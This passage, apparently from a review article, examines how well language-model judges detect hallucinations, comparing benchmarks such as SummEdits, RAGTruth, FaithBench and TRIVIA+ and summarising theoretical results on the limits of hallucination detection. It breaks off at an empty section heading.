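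The difficulty levels are partly circular, because the three models that defined them also appear as judges. Their F1 fell by 0.33 to 0.35 between easy and hard answers, more than that of any other general-purpose model. But every other model also scored lower on the hard answers, so the levels don't only reflect errors specific to those three. Nearly every false answer was included only if at least one model failed to detect it, so the same judges would probably do better on false answers that hadn't been selected this way.

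MedHallu's definition of a hallucination is also unusually broad. About 76% of its false answers belong to a category for misunderstanding the question. In the paper's example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. This is true but doesn't answer the question. Another category covers incomplete answers, such as "Penicillin kills bacteria" when the question is how penicillin treats strep throat. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caught only 54% of incomplete answers, compared with 77% of those with fabricated evidence, though the fabricated-evidence category has only about 50 answers. A judge that accepts the penicillin answer may be using a narrower definition of hallucination.

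### One kind of error at a time

Inserted errors are a good way to test which mistakes a judge catches. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) used 150 sentences from the rule-generated data behind FactCC, the early classifier described above. Of these, 25 were correct, and 25 contained each of five errors: a swapped date, entity (such as a name), number or pronoun, or an added negation. In one example, an article reports that Mary Berry said she was leaving a television baking show, and the altered sentence calls her "he". The table shows how often the judges gave the right verdict.

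| Judge | Correct sentences | Dates | Entities | Negations | Numbers | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 87% | 82% | 64% | 88% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 1.3 | 72% | 82% | 80% | 89% | 90% | 78% |
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 48% | 45% | 65% | 52% | 39% |
| Average of 17 models | 82% | 45% | 44% | 56% | 49% | 39% |

Pronoun swaps were the hardest errors to detect on average, and negations were the easiest. The percentages average over many prompts, some with solved examples and some that told the model to act as a journalist, so they understate how well a plain instruction could work. With zero-shot prompts alone, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 91%. The test also used very few sentences, only 25 per error type. A judge that catches 19 of 25 has a detection rate of 76%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 57% to 89%, and running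 more prompts on the same 25 sentences doesn't remove that uncertainty.

Laban and colleagues knew what each error was, so they could also check whether the judges had identified it correctly. They asked the judges to flag one type of error and ignore the other four. Flagging everything would have given a precision of 20%, and GPT-4's zero-shot precision ranged from 20% to 31%, with recall of at least 88%. It flagged most errors of the requested type but mostly failed to ignore the others. Annotators also read more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models, and only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard correctly explained the error more than half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo was more accurate than Claude 1.3 but gave only about half as many correct explanations, so it probably reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reason.

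In SummEdits, a larger test of faithfulness from the same paper, the supported summaries contain edits too. An annotator first checked a summary against its document. GPT-3.5-turbo then produced many slightly edited versions, and the same annotator marked each one as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. In a summary about training image generators on limited data, changing "boosts" to "improves" keeps the summary faithful, but changing "limited" to "abundant" doesn't. A model therefore can't identify unsupported summaries by detecting signs of editing, as it could in a test that compares altered text with untouched text. Labeling cost only about $300 for each of ten subject areas because the annotator had already read the document. After the researchers dropped the borderline cases, annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92.

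Zero-shot GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 82.4% on the 6,348 summaries, compared with 71.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo and an estimated 90.9% for people. GPT-4 reached 88.9% when it also saw the unedited summary, so most of its remaining difficulty was in finding the detail that didn't match the document.

On SummEdits, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 93% for negations, 87% for invented facts, 82% for changed entities and 81% for words swapped for their opposites. It rose from 81% for summaries with one type of error to 94% for those with all four. Test makers can therefore change a judge's score considerably by choosing which types of error to insert and how many. GPT-3.5-turbo largely determined the mix of errors in SummEdits, where 78% of the inconsistent summaries have a changed entity and 18% have an added negation.

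### Errors in a chain of reasoning

The same method works on reasoning, where each step has to follow from the ones before it. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 step-by-step mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The judge received the earlier steps and the altered step, and decided whether the altered step followed from the earlier ones. To measure false alarms, they repeated the test with the original step in place.

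In a second test, the judge read the whole solution and had to find the faulty step, if there was one.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered steps caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: correct steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: flagged when altered | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: flagged when correct | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
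| Whole solution: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but its lead over o4-mini was not statistically significant, and it flagged almost three times as many correct steps as o4-mini did. A test with only altered steps would have ranked DeepSeek-V3.1 first, even though its balanced accuracy on single steps was the lowest of the three judges, at about 83%, compared with 86% for GPT-4.1 and 91% for o4-mini.

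On whole solutions, the judges still noticed most of the errors, but false alarms were much more common. Even o4-mini, with a 94% detection rate, flagged 40% of the solutions that had no error, so it would do badly as a filter for reasoning that is mostly sound.

In the single-step results, o4-mini detected 93% of steps with only a number changed and 95% of those with a changed operator, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. It caught only 81% of steps with moderate rewording, although there were just 37 of those. The steps it missed contained fewer mathematical symbols on average, so it had less to check exactly against the earlier steps. Mittal and Arike acknowledge that a model may recognize some altered steps from their wording, without checking the logic.

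### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of the wording that correlates with the label but has no bearing on whether the claim is supported. HaluEval could easily contain one, because ChatGPT wrote all the wrong answers to its questions, while the right answers came from an existing dataset. A detector could do very well by recognizing ChatGPT's phrasing, without checking any facts. Pandit and colleagues removed one possible cue from MedHallu by matching the lengths of the true and false answers, but its false answers also all come from one model.

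Chen and colleagues found that HaluEval's two classes are very easy to separate after training. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on its labels reached an F1 of 0.996, compared with 0.825 for their zero-shot judge. They also used a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers and plotted the results in two dimensions. HaluEval's hallucinated answers formed a separate cluster, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, which contain natural errors, were mixed in with the supported ones. Because the researchers fitted the plot on labelled training data, it shows that the difference is easy to learn, but not that a zero-shot judge can easily detect it.

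The trained model's F1 was only 0.66 to 0.67 on the two sets with natural errors, but surface cues may not explain the whole gap. HaluEval's question set has 20,000 items, about six times as many as TRIVIA+, and the amount of training data matters a lot. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026), a smaller detector's F1 rose from 0.01 with 2,100 HaluEval training examples to 0.70 with 5,300 and 0.95 with 21,000.

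They also tested for surface cues more directly by removing the source from the test items. If a detector works by comparing the answer with the source, it should do much worse without the source.

| HaluEval task | F1 with source | F1 without source |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Chundru and Biswas conclude from the overall drop, from 0.91 to 0.82, that their detector reasons from the source. That is believable for summaries, where the score without the source, 0.73, is not far above the 0.67 for flagging everything. But on questions the detector did almost as well without the source. They suggest that this is because the wrong answers contain implausible names and numbers. A difference in writing style would give the same result, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

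What the detector had learned did not help it on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims written by people. Its accuracy of 34.9% and F1 of 0.517 are exactly what it would have scored by flagging all 106 test claims. The unfamiliar scientific vocabulary may have caused some of this failure.

Surface cues are a smaller problem for a zero-shot judge, because it wasn't trained on the labels and so can't have learned from them which style of answer is usually wrong. Chen and colleagues' zero-shot judge had about the same balanced accuracy on HaluEval as on RAGTruth, so there is no sign that inserted errors were easier for it to detect. A larger concern is that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make when trying to answer correctly. For example, an instruction to swap a date produces wrong dates even if models rarely get dates wrong.

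Inserted errors are still useful for comparing a judge's sensitivity to different mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo caught 89% of swapped numbers and 64% of swapped entities. Its overall recall depends on how common each type of error is in practice, but these two rates don't. If they carried over to real answers with only these two types of error, it would catch 84% of errors when four in five were wrong numbers, but only 69% when four in five were wrong entities.

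## Tests on errors that models made unprompted

When a model is trying to answer correctly, nobody knows in advance whether or where it made errors, so people have to check each answer against its source. In the main test sets of this kind, the judge sees the source, and the human labels measure faithfulness to that source.

### How researchers found the errors

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave 2,965 tasks to six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) and collected 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions from three web passages, summarized news articles, or described a restaurant or bar from a structured record and a few customer reviews. Two people with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The first two agreed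 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were unsupported.

The errors can be small. In one case, the source recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks.

The annotators found hallucinations in 43% of the responses. The rate was 69% for business descriptions and about 30% for the other two tasks. Across models, the rate ranged from under 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral 7B. Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions. The reverse is true in tests with swapped dates and names, because a swapped detail nearly always contradicts the source.

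*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced a broader collection, LLM-AggreFact. It combines ten existing datasets in which people checked single claims against a document, and it excludes data with inserted errors. The test portion has about 13,000 claims. In nine of the datasets, the claims come from summaries of news, interviews and meetings or from answers by chatbots and AI search engines. The tenth contains sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia. For some answers, the evidence was retrieved only after the model had written them, so the model had not always seen the document that the judge receives.

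In one example from LLM-AggreFact, a guest on a news programme accepts that airlines can't control the weather but insists that they can control labour problems. The generated summary mentions airlines that blame both and adds that "experts disagree". The guest disagreed only about labour, so part of the claim has no support. To notice this, a judge has to combine two remarks and use them to check the weather and labour parts of the claim separately.

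Good models make few errors, so finding them by paying people to read the answers is expensive. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues therefore looked for questions likely to produce errors. They gave a large commercial model questions from five public datasets and kept those where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions. This raised the share of hallucinated answers to 35% without anyone altering an answer. The commercial model still hallucinated in only 18% of its answers, while each of the other two did so in over 40%.

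TRIVIA+ also has much longer sources, up to 94,000 characters, while the longest source for a RAGTruth question has about 2,800. The length made labelling difficult. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues collected two to six votes on each answer and used the majority label for each sentence.

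### Zero-shot scores in 2024

Niu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo a source and a response, and asked whether the response contained hallucinations and, if so, where. The table compares the models' F1 on the test set with the F1 from flagging every response. The share of responses with hallucinations in each of the three tasks is an estimate based on the published recalls.

| Task | Share hallucinated | Flag everything | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
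|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 18% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Business descriptions | 64% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| News summaries | 23% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All | 35% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

(For GPT-4 Turbo on questions, the paper prints 0.456, but its precision and recall give 0.486.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than flagging everything on any of the three tasks. GPT-4 Turbo was clearly better on questions and summaries, but it flagged practically all of the business descriptions, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. Its F1 of 0.78 on the descriptions was its highest on any task, even though it barely distinguished good ones from bad ones.

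Across all three tasks, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged about 60% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. It was worse at locating errors. It marked 61% of the hallucinated text, but only 18% of the text it marked was hallucinated. The prompt asked the models to list hallucinated passages, which may have encouraged them to find some. A plain yes-or-no question might have produced fewer false alarms.

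These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, on nearly the same responses, gpt-6-sol caught almost as many of the hallucinated ones with only about half as many false alarms. On business descriptions, where GPT-4 Turbo performed close to chance, Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 79% for gpt-6-sol.

In *MiniCheck*, zero-shot GPT-4 had the highest average balanced accuracy of eight prompted models, 75.3% across the ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact. Its scores ranged from 59.2% on ExpertQA, which has answers to questions written by specialists, to 87.8% on Reveal. All 18 systems in the comparison, including ten that weren't prompted chat models, scored between 52% and 60% on ExpertQA, so the difficulty probably lies in the dataset or its labels rather than in any particular judge.

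Tang and colleagues also split each claim into two to four separate facts and had GPT-4 check them one at a time. This raised the average only from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost. GPT-4 could apparently consider the parts of a single sentence separately without this step, although the result is little evidence about answers several paragraphs long.

### Why judges scored near chance on FaithBench

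Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) reported much lower zero-shot balanced accuracies in *FaithBench*: 57.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, 56.3% for GPT-4o, 53.5% for GPT-4 and 44.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where guessing would give 50%. The way they selected the summaries explains much of the difference.

Bao and colleagues began with a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, for which many models summarize the same short passages. Five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo prompted as judges, checked the summaries by ten of these models. The researchers called a summary "challenging" if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept a passage only if at least seven of its ten summaries were challenging. They wanted to avoid spending experts' time on errors that any detector would catch. After they removed garbled passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained.

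Selecting items this way lowers the scores of the judges involved, however good they are. When two yes-or-no judges disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on disputed items is always 50%. The effect is weaker with five judges but still large. If each judged 80% of all summaries correctly and their errors were independent, each would be right on only 56% of the summaries that split them three to two.

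GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were not among the five detectors, but they are closely related to two that were and probably make many of the same mistakes. The selection also removed easy cases, which would lower any detector's score. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to challenging summaries.

Later results support this explanation. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested newer judges on FaithBench and three other sets of summaries with human labels. The table gives the judges' zero-shot balanced accuracy on two of these four sets, with the same prompt throughout.

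| Test set | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (summaries by older models) | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| RAGTruth, summaries only | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| TofuEval (meeting summaries) | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| FaithBench | 62.5% | 63.3% |

GPT-4o detects errors fairly well on three of these sets but poorly on FaithBench, whose summaries it helped select. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high was not used in the selection and also did badly, so these summaries are hard for other models too. With a different prompt, o3-mini-high reached 68.8%, the best zero-shot result in the paper.

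GPT-4o scored 62.5%, six points higher than in the original study, although the prompt was almost the same. The main difference was in the labels. FaithBench has two labels for borderline cases. "Benign" means the summary adds something the passage doesn't support but a reader would accept, and "questionable" means people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Bao and colleagues counted benign cases as supported and questionable ones as hallucinated, and used the worst label any annotator gave. Tamber and colleagues went by the majority of annotators and left out both borderline groups.

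People also found these summaries hard to judge. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, but their agreement was sometimes no better than chance when they worked independently. It improved a lot after they discussed their differences. Some of the passages were also built to confuse a summarizer. One has a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, next to a sentence about *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album. Nobody asked GPT-4o to make this error, but such passages are rare in ordinary use.

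FaithBench therefore gives a poor estimate of how often a judge is right in general. It is more useful for finding which errors judges miss and comparing new judges on those errors.

### One judge on three test sets

Chen and colleagues used a single prompt to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of natural errors. One of these, Dolly, is a small set of answers by seven older models.

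| Test set | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions only | 0.482 | 0.856 | 21% | 0.617 | 0.31 |
| Dolly | 0.646 | 0.655 | 27% | 0.651 | 0.62 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.601 | 0.821 | 29% | 0.694 | 0.52 |

Despite its low F1 on RAGTruth, the judge caught the largest share of hallucinated answers there and raised the fewest false alarms. More than half of its flags were still wrong, because supported answers outnumbered hallucinated ones by more than four to one. On the same task, GPT-4 Turbo caught slightly more hallucinated answers (91%) but wrongly flagged about 40% of the supported ones, roughly twice as many as the judge did. Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to both better models and their carefully written prompt, but their results don't show how much each contributed.

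On Dolly, the judge missed about a third of the hallucinated answers. The set is small, so chance could explain some of the gap between it and the other two sets.

The TRIVIA+ result is probably the most informative of the three, because the set is larger than Dolly and its labels come from more votes than RAGTruth's. The judge caught four in five hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged almost three in ten supported ones. That is accurate enough to help decide which answers a person should check first, but not to delete answers automatically.

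### Five types of hallucination

The newest results come from Liu and colleagues, who tested gpt-6-sol in October 2026 on 9,852 items from six datasets. They divided hallucinations into five types and asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about each. A factual contradiction conflicts with known facts, while a factual fabrication presents an invented, unverifiable or overstated claim as established. For these two types, the model received no source and had to rely on its internal knowledge. Context inconsistency means that a text is unfaithful to a supplied source. Logical inconsistency means that a text contradicts itself, and instruction inconsistency means that a response breaks an explicit instruction, such as a request to use no spaces.

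The prompt defined one type of error and instructed the judge to ignore the others. gpt-6-sol returned a verdict and its own probability estimates, with no explanation. Its balanced accuracy was 81.6% for factual contradiction, 82.1% for fabrication, 82.7% for context inconsistency, 77.1% for logical inconsistency and 78.9% for instruction inconsistency.

Those scores are fairly even, but the results for individual datasets vary more. Two of the datasets contain errors that were inserted deliberately. GPT-4o added a factual error to responses in HADTest, and ContraDoc consists of documents with added contradictions.

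| Type | Dataset | Errors | Balanced accuracy | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | FAVABench | Natural | 67.3% | 17% | 48% |
| Factual contradiction | HADTest | Inserted | 80.4% | 28% | 12% |
| Factual fabrication | FAVABench | Natural | 68.4% | 41% | 22% |
| Factual fabrication | HADTest | Inserted | 92.6% | 8% | 7% |
| Context inconsistency | RAGTruth | Natural | 82.7% | 6% | 29% |
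| Logical inconsistency | ContraDoc | Inserted | 77.7% | 31% | 13% |
| Logical inconsistency | ROSCOE | Natural | 65.2% | 63% | 7% |
| Instruction inconsistency | IF-RewardBench | Natural | 78.9% | 14% | 28% |

The combined score for factual contradiction, 81.6%, is higher than gpt-6-sol's score on either dataset and overstates how well the model did. It flagged a far larger share of items on FAVABench than on HADTest. FAVABench supplies most of the hallucinated items (224 of 344) and HADTest most of the clean ones (1,124 of 1,277), so the combined score mostly reflects the high catch rate on FAVABench and the low false-alarm rate on HADTest.

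For all three types with both natural and inserted errors, gpt-6-sol did worse on the natural ones, by 12 to 24 points. This is some of the best evidence that tests on inserted errors overstate how well a judge will do in practice. But the datasets also differ in subject, length and labelling rules, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to how the errors arose. In ROSCOE, which contains step-by-step reasoning, annotators were asked about incoherent reasoning as well as contradiction, so the label is broader than the question put to the judge. gpt-6-sol reached 84% on ROSCOE's arithmetic problems and was close to chance on two of its three other sources.

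Only RAGTruth combines natural errors with a supplied source, so gpt-6-sol's score of 82.7% there is the most relevant one for checking answers against documents. The model's main weakness on RAGTruth was raising false alarms. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each type, and the number of false alarms can depend heavily on the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini had 117 false alarms and 2 misses with one prompt, and 32 false alarms and 24 misses with another, on the same set of answers.

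The judge's stated confidence wasn't much help in finding its mistakes. Across the five types, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. Someone who rechecked only the decisions below 90% confidence would miss most of the errors.

It is also unclear how well RAGTruth scores apply to text by current models, because the newest models that generated its answers date from 2023. The specialised judge pplx had a balanced accuracy of 85% on answers by Llama 2 and Mistral but only 54% on answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that hallucinated least. gpt-6-sol scored between 78% and 81% on all three groups. Better generators may therefore make errors that are harder to catch, but a strong judge seems less affected, at least with these older models.

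### Errors that are still hard to catch

Subtle overstatement is one of the clearer weaknesses. Niu and colleagues labelled an error "subtle" if the response used a term with a different implication or severity, or added an inferred detail or sentiment that the source doesn't state. gpt-6-sol caught 95% of the RAGTruth responses with at least one evident error, but 78% of those with only subtle errors. The second group had just 77 responses, so the 95% interval for its rate is about 67% to 86%, still clearly below the rate for evident errors. For pplx, the rates were 71% and 42%.

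Recall also depends on the number of errors in a response. gpt-6-sol caught 91% of responses with one marked error and 99% of those with two or more. A judge needs to detect only one error to flag a response correctly, so responses with several errors raise its recall. As generators improve and more of their flawed responses contain only one error, recall could fall even if the judge detects individual errors as well as before.

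Some summaries in FaithBench differ from their source passages in slight details of timing that many readers would miss. One passage says that the actress Sheryl Lee completed the revival of *Twin Peaks* in 2016 and gives 2017 as the year of the series. The summary says she reprised her role in 2017, which the annotators labelled a clear hallucination. Another passage says that police inquiries "were ongoing", and its summary says that the police are currently conducting them. The annotators labelled that questionable.

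Plausible additions are also difficult, because researchers disagree about whether they are errors. RAGTruth counts details that aren't in the source as hallucinated, even if they may be true. Examples include the name of a local official and a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. FaithBench treats an addition as benign, and so as supported, if common knowledge backs it up. For example, calling *Finding Dory* a film is benign when the passage mentions only its directors and screenwriters. A judge that consistently applies one of these rules will lose points on the test set that uses the other.

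Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, criticized FaithBench's borderline labels as too vague to apply consistently, and gave these additions a category of their own. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ outside knowledge about the world and $s$ a sentence in the summary. The sentence is "out-dependent" if the document alone doesn't imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do:

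$$D\not\models s\quad\text{and}\quad E\cup D\models s$$

In their example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus in 1963 became the youngest person to wear a green jacket and later collected his sixth. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can infer this from the article. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page whenever they used this label, which gives the decision a firmer basis than asking whether a reader would welcome the addition.

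Ding and colleagues took passages from FaithBench, added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B to the existing ones, and labelled 2,044 sentences. Averaged across the models, about 9% of the sentences were out-dependent, meaning that their label depends on the rule used. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were outright hallucinations. With a strong generator, out-dependent sentences may therefore be about as common as clear errors, and a judge's precision could change a great deal depending on whether the test counts them as hallucinations.

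TRIVIA+ provides little evidence on this point because most of its hallucinated answers contradict the article. Chen and colleagues' judge caught 83% of the contradictions and 74% of the answers with unsupported additions. Based on the published percentages, the test portion had only 27 answers with unsupported additions, and the difference in detection rates was not statistically significant.

Long sources may be another weakness, but the evidence is not clear-cut. On TRIVIA+, the zero-shot judge's F1 fell from 0.72 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters to 0.62 for longer ones, which Chen and colleagues describe as a sharp decline. But the share of hallucinated answers also fell with length, and that lowers F1 even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. The last column of the table gives the F1 the judge would have had if those two rates had been the same at every length.

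| Source length (characters) | Share hallucinated | Flag everything | Judge's F1 | F1 with constant error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 40.0% | 0.57 | 0.712 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 36.6% | 0.54 | 0.722 | 0.71 |
| Over 5,000 | 27.8% | 0.44 | 0.621 | 0.64 |

Class sizes alone would have produced a drop of about 0.07, out of the 0.10 observed. The test portion probably has only about 200 answers with long sources, so the remaining 0.03 could easily be chance. The judge's lead over flagging everything was 0.19 for both medium and long sources. (The hallucinated shares are for the whole dataset, and those in the test portion may differ a little.)

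Other methods did lose accuracy on long sources. SelfCheckGPT, using the same Claude model, fell from 0.73 to 0.51, which is more than the class sizes can explain. A zero-shot judge may also lose accuracy on much longer sources. The results for the longest group can't rule this out, because the group starts at 5,000 characters, or about two pages, and combines such sources with ones almost twenty times as long. FaithBench can't rule it out either, because three-quarters of its passages have fewer than about 380 words.

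## Judging claims without a source

Without a source, a judge has to use what it learned in training to decide whether a claim is true, so it can also fail because it hasn't learned the fact. Two theoretical results from 2025 on what a model can learn about truth from text help explain the experiments, although neither describes a prompted judge exactly.

### Errors in generating and errors in classifying

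Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the rate at which a model generates errors can't be much lower than twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. The proof covers base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet tuned to act as assistants.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ a set of plausible errors, of sizes $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$. The training text is a sample from a distribution $p$ that contains only valid statements. The model generates statement $x$ with probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and $\text{err}$ is the total probability it gives to errors.

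The same model can serve as a classifier. It accepts $x$ as valid if $\hat{p}(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors drawn at random from $\mathcal{E}$, each equally likely. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test items the classifier gets wrong, then

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\left|\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})\right|$$

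Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of statements above the cut-off, and $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability under $p$. This difference measures one kind of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after this first stage of training, since otherwise just scaling those probabilities up or down could reduce the training loss.

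The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error whose probability is above the cut-off. Each such error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

The second kind is a valid statement below the cut-off, which the classifier wrongly rejects. If these statements have total probability $b$ under $p$, they make up $b/2$ of the test. The probability that the model places below the cut-off must also be within $\delta$ of $b$. Valid statements account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of it, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

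Suppose the training text doesn't mention a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}=0.5$. No date is above the cut-off, so $\delta=0$. The bound is $1-1/364$ and the model's real error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 0.9973. If 20% of birthday questions concern such people and the model always answers the rest correctly, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.10, the bound is 0.197 and the real error rate is 0.199.

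The share of facts that a model has never seen can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If many facts appear only once, many others were probably left out by chance. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) used this estimate in a simpler setting, without questions or "I don't know" answers. In the 2025 version, if 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms lower the guaranteed rate to about 18%.

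For detection, it helps to rearrange the inequality:

$$\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(\text{err}+\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}+\delta\right)$$

A calibrated base model that rarely generates errors must therefore be good at separating valid statements from random errors. This is some reason to expect a model to detect errors without being trained to, but it doesn't guarantee a good judge. The theorem's classifier applies a cut-off to the model's own probabilities, while a prompted judge writes a verdict, and the two may disagree. The theorem also uses random errors. In practice, the errors are ones that were likely enough for some model to write, and these are probably much harder to reject than a date picked at random.

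The bound also does little to constrain models after tuning, which can be poorly calibrated. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is close to 1, so the bound is trivial. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

### Why true statements alone aren't enough

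Training text consists mostly of statements that someone put forward as true. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could learn from true statements alone. In their setup, the real world is one of a list of possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can look up which statements are true in each possible world and check whether the generator would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the generator ever produces anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

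Researchers have proved that a successful detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when some algorithm could work out from the same true statements which world is real. This second problem, called language identification, has been studied since the 1960s and is impossible for most lists of worlds. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes that identification fails even for the collection of all regular languages, a basic class of text patterns.

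A small example shows the difficulty. Let statement $k$ be "the catalogue has an entry number $k$". In world 1 only the first statement is true, in world 2 only the first two, and so on. In one more world, the catalogue is endless and every statement is true. The generator asserts all the statements, so it hallucinates in every world except the endless one.

Now show the detector statement 1 over and over. It must eventually guess that the generator hallucinates, since world 1 might be the real one. When it does, add statement 2 and repeat until it guesses the same again, as it must in case world 2 is real. Carrying on like this eventually shows every statement, so the real world is the endless one and the generator never hallucinates. But the detector has accused it infinitely many times, so it fails. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples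 of some number, and state that no detector exists for it. That is a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far eventually identifies the world. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

The two problems are equally hard because a solution to either one can be used to solve the other. An algorithm that identifies the real world can check the generator's statements against that world. Conversely, someone with a working detector can test each candidate world as if it were a generator. A candidate that lacks a true statement drops out when that statement appears, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains false statements. The first candidate to pass both tests is the real world.

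The difficulty disappears if the detector also sees every false statement, labelled as false, because it then only has to check whether the generator produces any of them. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every countable list of worlds. They didn't establish how many labelled false statements a detector would need, or what happens if some labels are wrong.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that every statement is plainly true or false, there are no prompts, the training data has no mistakes, and the detector has unlimited computing power and time. The detector also gives one verdict on everything the generator could ever produce, which is a much stricter task than judging a single claim. A detector that is usually right about single claims could still fail this test.

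The negative result also assumes learning from true statements alone, and developers don't train chat models that way. Their training text includes corrections and debunked myths, and people mark bad answers during tuning. Karbasi and colleagues see their theorem as support for such feedback. Chat models receive this feedback before any zero-shot test, so the theorem doesn't imply that zero-shot judges must fail.

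### Errors from real conversations

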